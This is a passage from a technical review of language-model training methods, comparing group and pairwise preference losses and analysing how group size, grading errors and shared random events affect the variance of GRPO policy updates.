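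These experiments compare different amounts of data for the same prompts, so they don't test groups against pairs at equal compute. Scores levelled off beyond groups of eight, possibly because larger positive and negative sets include responses closer to the middle of the quality range, which the reward model is more likely to put in the wrong set.

*GroupDPO* does not deliberately add wrong labels to its data, but we can calculate from the loss formulas how each loss would respond to one. Suppose responses A and B are labeled positive, C and D are labeled negative, and the model scores the four 2, 1, 0 and 3. D is an excellent answer that the judge has put in the wrong set. The table gives the size of the gradient that lowers each negative response's score.

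| Loss | Downward push on C | Downward push on D |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All-pairs | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| MPO | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Softmax | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Softmax pushes the good answer down almost twice as hard as All-pairs does, because it concentrates on the negative response with the highest score. This helps when the label is right and the model has overrated a bad answer. Whether it helps overall depends on how many high-scoring negatives are mislabelled, which a developer can estimate by checking a sample by hand.

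Group losses can also be less stable than a single pair. The results above all include an NLL term for the positive responses. The paper also reports results for Gemma trained without it, at β = 2. The final model's average score was 24.1 for a random pair and 8.6 for Margin, compared with 27.9 before any preference training. With the term included, the final scores were 31.3 and 29.7. Adding the NLL term, which doesn't compare responses, therefore prevented a collapse that using groups had not.

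### The results side by side

Two other results are similarly mixed. In 2024, *LiPO* reported that its listwise loss outperformed DPO, but that loss is a weighted sum over pairs. In the *ECHO* experiments, lists of four improved the ordering of responses on the driving data but not on UltraFeedback.

The table separates the experiments by what they changed.

| Study | What changed | Group size | Source of noise | Result |
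|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Loss and amount of data | 4 | Added to rewards and labels | Lists ahead in 11 of 12 settings, by 0.027 on average in the nine with noise |
| Choi and colleagues | Feedback | About 47 segments per list | Up to 30% wrong answers in one test | Lists 74.8%, separate pairs 53.7% without noise; lists also lost less with noise |
| Choi and colleagues | Loss | 10 segments at a time | None added | Pairwise loss ahead in 11 of 16 cases |
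| Katkuri and colleagues | Loss | 3, 4 or 5 | The judge's own mistakes | Joint 52%, split 54%; no significant difference |
| *GroupDPO* | Amount of data | 8 or 16 | The reward model's or answer checker's mistakes | All pairs beat a random pair on three of four models |
| *GroupDPO* | Loss | 8 or 16 | The same | All-pairs best of the group losses on two models and worst on two |

Training on more of the responses in a group usually helps, but a joint loss over the group does not reliably beat a loss over all its pairs. This roughly matches the earlier calculations for rankings, where most of the gain comes from the extra responses and the joint and pairwise fits differ by only a few per cent, too little for experiments like these to detect.

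## Do larger groups make policy updates steadier?

A larger group gives a steadier update from each prompt, mostly because it contains more answers. When the total number of answers is fixed, the benefit is much smaller. In a typical case, moving from groups of 2 to groups of 16 removes slightly less than half of the noise variance within prompts, but each batch covers only an eighth as many prompts.

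GRPO assigns credit to each of a prompt's K answers by comparing it with the rest of the group. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker usually gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0. The update then has a simple form.

### From rewards to a contrast

Suppose m of the K answers are correct. The mean reward is m/K, and the standard deviation is

sd = √[m(K − m)]/K

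In a group of K answers with m correct, subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives every correct answer an advantage of √[(K − m)/m] and every wrong answer an advantage of −√[m/(K − m)].

Let u_i = ∇ log π(y_i|x) be the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters raises the log-probability of answer i fastest. Leaving out the KL penalty and the limits on update size, GRPO moves the parameters along the average of A_i u_i. Correct answers make up a share m/K of that average, so their combined weight is (m/K)(1 − m/K)/sd. The numerator equals sd², which leaves a weight of sd. The wrong answers have a combined weight of −sd, so

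(1/K) Σ A_i u_i = sd × (ū₊ − ū₋)

where ū₊ is the average direction of the correct answers and ū₋ that of the wrong ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove this identity for policies with any number of parameters. If two of eight answers are correct, for example, their advantages are 1.73 each and the other six have −0.58. The two groups' combined weights are 0.43 and −0.43.

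When m of K answers are correct, the difference between the correct and wrong answers' averages equals the average difference over all m(K − m) pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards is therefore an all-pairs method, although its usual formula contains no pairs. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) shows that the pairwise form still holds under PPO-style limits. With a limit ε, raising a correct answer's probability above 1 + ε times its earlier value no longer improves the objective, nor does lowering a wrong answer's probability below 1 − ε times its earlier value.

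### What remains with two answers

With K = 2, a group produces an update only when one answer is correct and the other is wrong. Their advantages are then 1 and −1, and the update is ½(u₊ − u₋).

This looks like DPO, whose gradient also points from the rejected answer towards the preferred one. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) call GRPO "secretly DPO" in the subtitle of *It Takes Two*. They argue that GRPO works because of this contrast, and that group size affects only how precisely the algorithm estimates it. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives a more careful version of the connection for right-or-wrong rewards, in which the two gradients combine the same pairwise differences but with different positive weights.

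Those weights behave differently during training. In DPO, the weight on a pair is β times the logistic function of the negative of the current margin. With β = 0.1, it starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.012 when the margin reaches 2. GRPO's weight on a mixed pair stays at ½, but GRPO samples new answers as the policy changes, so mixed pairs become rare once the policy answers a prompt correctly nearly every time.

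In larger groups, GRPO's weights also depend on which other answers are present. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example of four answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The advantages of the first two differ by 2 if they are the only answers in the group, but by about 0.9 in the full group, because the other answers increase the standard deviation. Other answers don't affect how DPO treats a pair, so "secretly DPO" correctly describes the direction of each pairwise push but not its strength.

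### Groups that teach nothing

A group whose answers all get the same reward contains no contrast. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, this happens with probability

p^K + (1 − p)^K

The table gives this probability for an evenly balanced prompt and a hard one. The last two columns give the average number of answers the policy must generate to get one group with a contrast.

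| K | No contrast, p = 0.5 | No contrast, p = 0.1 | Answers per useful group, p = 0.5 | Answers per useful group, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 65.6% | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 43.0% | 8.1 | 14.0 |
| 16 | 0.003% | 18.5% | 16.0 | 19.6 |

Real collections contain many prompts that are very hard or very easy for a given model. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would have no contrast. Drawing groups directly from the recorded answers gave a figure within two percentage points of that.

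Larger groups reduce this share, but hard prompts need more answers, not necessarily larger groups. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt with p = 0.1. As one group, they contain a contrast with probability 0.81. If the developer splits them into eight pairs, at least one pair contains a contrast with probability 0.80. Splitting discards comparisons between answers in different pairs, which makes the update noisier, but it rarely removes every contrast from a set that had one.

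DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward and samples more prompts to replace them. This keeps the number of useful groups steady but requires generating extra answers. However, Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, got the best overall results from DAPO with this feature switched off. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) instead varies the number of answers by prompt, because a fixed group of eight can be too small for a hard question and larger than necessary for an easy one.

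### The same number of answers, divided differently

Larger groups make updates steadier in the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, rescaled so that the average update doesn't depend on the group size K. If the directions u_i are perpendicular and equally long, and the signal in any one answer is small compared with its noise, the noise variance of one group's update is proportional to 1/(K − 1).

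If each batch has the same number of prompts, pairs give 15 times the noise variance of groups of 16, but they use an eighth as many answers. If pairs get eight times as many prompts, so that the total number of answers is the same, the ratio falls to 15/8, or about 1.9. The remaining difference comes from the same factor of K/(K − 1) that applied to an item minus the mean of the others, which is 2 for pairs and 16/15 for groups of 16.

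Pairs cover more prompts, which also averages out differences between prompts. If prompts differ enough, pairs give a steadier batch update overall than larger groups do, as in the earlier example where a feature's value varied from prompt to prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes group size affect the relative weight of different prompts as well as the noise. On average, the update for a prompt is its expected contrast multiplied by the expected standard deviation. For K = 2, this multiplier is p(1 − p), and the average update is exactly the gradient of the success rate. For very large groups, the multiplier approaches √[p(1 − p)]. The multiplier for a prompt with p = 0.1 is therefore 36% of the multiplier for p = 0.5 in pairs, 45% in groups of eight and 60% in very large groups. Increasing K under GRPO thus also shifts weight towards the hardest and easiest prompts.

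Bay and Yearick use the same average to recommend group sizes. To reach 95% of the large-group value, a prompt with p = 0.5 needs 11 answers and one with p = 0.05 needs 69. These sizes are targets only for a developer who wants the large-group weighting. They are based on the average size of the update, which a developer can also change with the learning rate, and don't account for its variance.

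Changing the baseline can also lower the variance, without sampling more answers. *When Right Meets Wrong* reports a reduction of 25% to 35% from doing so. Its method drops the division by the standard deviation and uses as its baseline the group mean plus twice the within-group covariance between the rewards and the change in each answer's log-probability relative to a reference policy. The covariance term keeps correct answers that the policy already favours from dominating the update.

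### Experiments on group size

The strongest experimental case for pairs comes from *It Takes Two*. GRPO with two answers per prompt kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16, while using 12.5% of the answers and 21% of the training time. Because the larger groups were deliberately given more answers in total, the result shows that most of the extra answers improved performance little, but it doesn't show that pairs would beat groups of 16 given the same number of answers. According to Lian, the method offsets the extra variance of small groups by putting more prompts in each batch, as the calculation above suggests.

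*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accepts the result but recommends pairs only when the policy succeeds 30% to 70% of the time. It recommends larger groups for hard problems, because both answers in a pair are often wrong when the success rate is below 10%. This advice makes sense if each prompt gets only one pair, but a developer can also return to a hard prompt and sample several more pairs, as the split of 16 answers showed.

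Lian compared 2, 4 and 8 answers per prompt on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that larger groups gave steadier training and higher accuracy with both GRPO and DAPO. Lian trained the models on the Countdown Game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and then tested them on general reasoning. Lian's summary does not mention the total number of answers. If each update used the same number of prompts, groups of eight had four times as many answers as pairs, which alone should have made training steadier. The finding would then be compatible with the one in *It Takes Two*, which measures how much performance remains after a large cut in sampling.

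*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in classical control tasks, which included balancing a pole on a cart and making simulated bodies run. Groups of eight usually did better than larger ones. This comparison held total experience equal at one million steps per agent, and each setting was run with ten random seeds. Larger groups complete fewer updates within such a budget, but smaller groups still did better when the researchers controlled for update frequency.

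De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the cause is how they formed the groups. These tasks have no prompts, so each group consisted of episodes (complete attempts) from simulators running in parallel. Episodes in the same group could start in different positions, and a lucky start helped only that episode, so the group had no single shared offset for the subtraction to remove.

This explains why comparing episodes works less well here than comparing answers to one prompt, but it doesn't fully explain why adding episodes would hurt. If starting positions are random, their effects act as extra noise in each reward, and a mean over more episodes should still be more precise. The result is also weak evidence about language models, which can start every answer from the same prompt. Even in control tasks, group size mattered less than having a learned value function. PPO, which has one, did much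 better than all the methods without one, except at balancing the pole. A value function can distinguish good steps from bad ones, while GRPO gives every step of an episode the same advantage.

### When a whole group shares the same luck

An agent that uses software tools can fail because of events it doesn't control, such as a temporary database outage. If this happens in one of eight attempts, GRPO treats that attempt as worse than the others. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studies an apparent remedy called paired rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and "paired" means that all the rollouts in a group, even a group of eight, face the same random events.

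Sharing events always makes reward differences within the group at least as precise, because it removes the variance caused by differences in luck between attempts. However, it can make the policy update less steady, as Sakib shows with an exact example.

In the example, the policy chooses between a right and a wrong action with equal probability, and the group contains eight choices. The grader marks a right action as wrong 10% of the time but never marks a wrong action as right. It can err independently on each choice, or one shared random event can make it mark every right action in the group as wrong.

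| Quantity | Separate errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference between two rewards | 0.495 | 0.450 |
| Variance of the policy update | 0.002615 | 0.005845 |

The variance of the reward difference falls by 9%, while the variance of the update more than doubles. Both designs have the same average update. (This update subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.)

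Suppose four of the eight actions are right. The policy has one parameter, and u is ½ for a right action and −½ for a wrong one. Without grading errors, the update is 0.25, and each right action contributes a quarter of it, or 0.0625. A separate error removes just one of these contributions, so the variance due to errors is

4 × 0.0625² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0014

A shared error removes all four at once and leaves an update of zero, which gives a variance of

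0.25² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0056

In both cases, the average update is 0.225. Sakib's totals also include the variation in how many of the eight actions are right.

The variance of the reward differences falls because, with shared errors, the grader can't mark one right action as right and another as wrong. When two random choices are both right, separate errors add 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the variance of their reward difference. This happens a quarter of the time, so sharing the errors reduces the variance by 0.18 / 4 = 0.045, which matches the improvement in the table.

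The policy update gains nothing from this improvement. Written over pairs, the update is

(1/K²) Σ_{i<j} (R_i − R_j)(u_i − u_j)

where R_i is the reward that the grader gives to choice i. Two right actions have the same direction u, so the second factor is zero and a false difference between their rewards does no harm. Only pairs with one right and one wrong action affect the update. Their reward difference is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1 under both designs. With separate errors, some pairs keep their contrast when others lose it, so the errors partly average out. With a shared error, every pair loses its contrast together.

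The shared error lowers the rewards of right actions from 1 to 0 and leaves those of wrong actions at 0. This removes the difference between them, so the error does not cancel like a shared offset.

In a language model, unlike in the example, two correct answers usually contain different text and so have different directions u. If grading errors give them different scores, the update pushes the policy towards one and away from the other, even though both are correct. In the next table, four of the eight answers are still correct and each direction has length ½. The table shows only the variance caused by grading errors.

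| Directions | Separate errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One for all right answers, its opposite for all wrong ones | 0.0014 | 0.0056 |
| All eight perpendicular | 0.0012 | 0.0007 |

With perpendicular directions, sharing errors reduces this part of the variance by 43%. Sakib derives the exact condition for any set of directions. Sharing lowers the variance if the average squared length of the error-free update is less than

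(1/K²) × the average of Σ ‖u_i − ū‖², summed over the correct answers

where ū is the group's average direction. In the one-parameter example, the left side is 0.0496 and the right side 0.0137, so sharing does harm.

Sakib then tested the idea on a 2-billion-parameter agent that used 13 tools to handle orders, refunds and deliveries in a simulated back office. The condition held, with the left side at 19% to 27% of the right. At all eight training checkpoints Sakib examined, sharing lowered the variance of the mean-centred update, by 21% to 30% for grading errors and by 40% to 63% for tool failures.

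The effect on learning was less clear. Every training run used 24 prompts per step, eight attempts per prompt and 100 steps, so the designs used the same total number of attempts. Sakib's preregistered criterion for success was an average gain of at least 0.03 in the success rate over the course of training, with a positive difference for all three random seeds. The results did not meet this criterion under either kind of noise. Under tool failures, the average gain was 0.037, but one seed showed a slight loss. The final success rate was 66.8% with shared events and 61.8% with separate ones. Under grading errors, the average gain was only 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.033.

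One possible reason is that sharing events leaves fewer groups with any difference in reward. Under tool failures, 52% to 54% of groups with shared events had identical rewards, compared with about 13% of groups with separate events. Some of the lost differences were due to luck alone, but others may have helped the agent learn to recover from a failure.

Losing contrasts often helped when there were grading errors. When all eight attempts were correct, separate errors created a false contrast in 56% of groups, while shared errors never did. If the grader wrongly fails one of eight correct attempts, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −2.47 and the others 0.35 each. False contrasts are more likely in larger groups. With a 10% error rate, the chance of one among correct answers is 18% for a pair, 57% for a group of eight and 81% for a group of 16. On easy prompts with an unreliable grader,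 some of the contrasts that a larger group adds are therefore grading errors.
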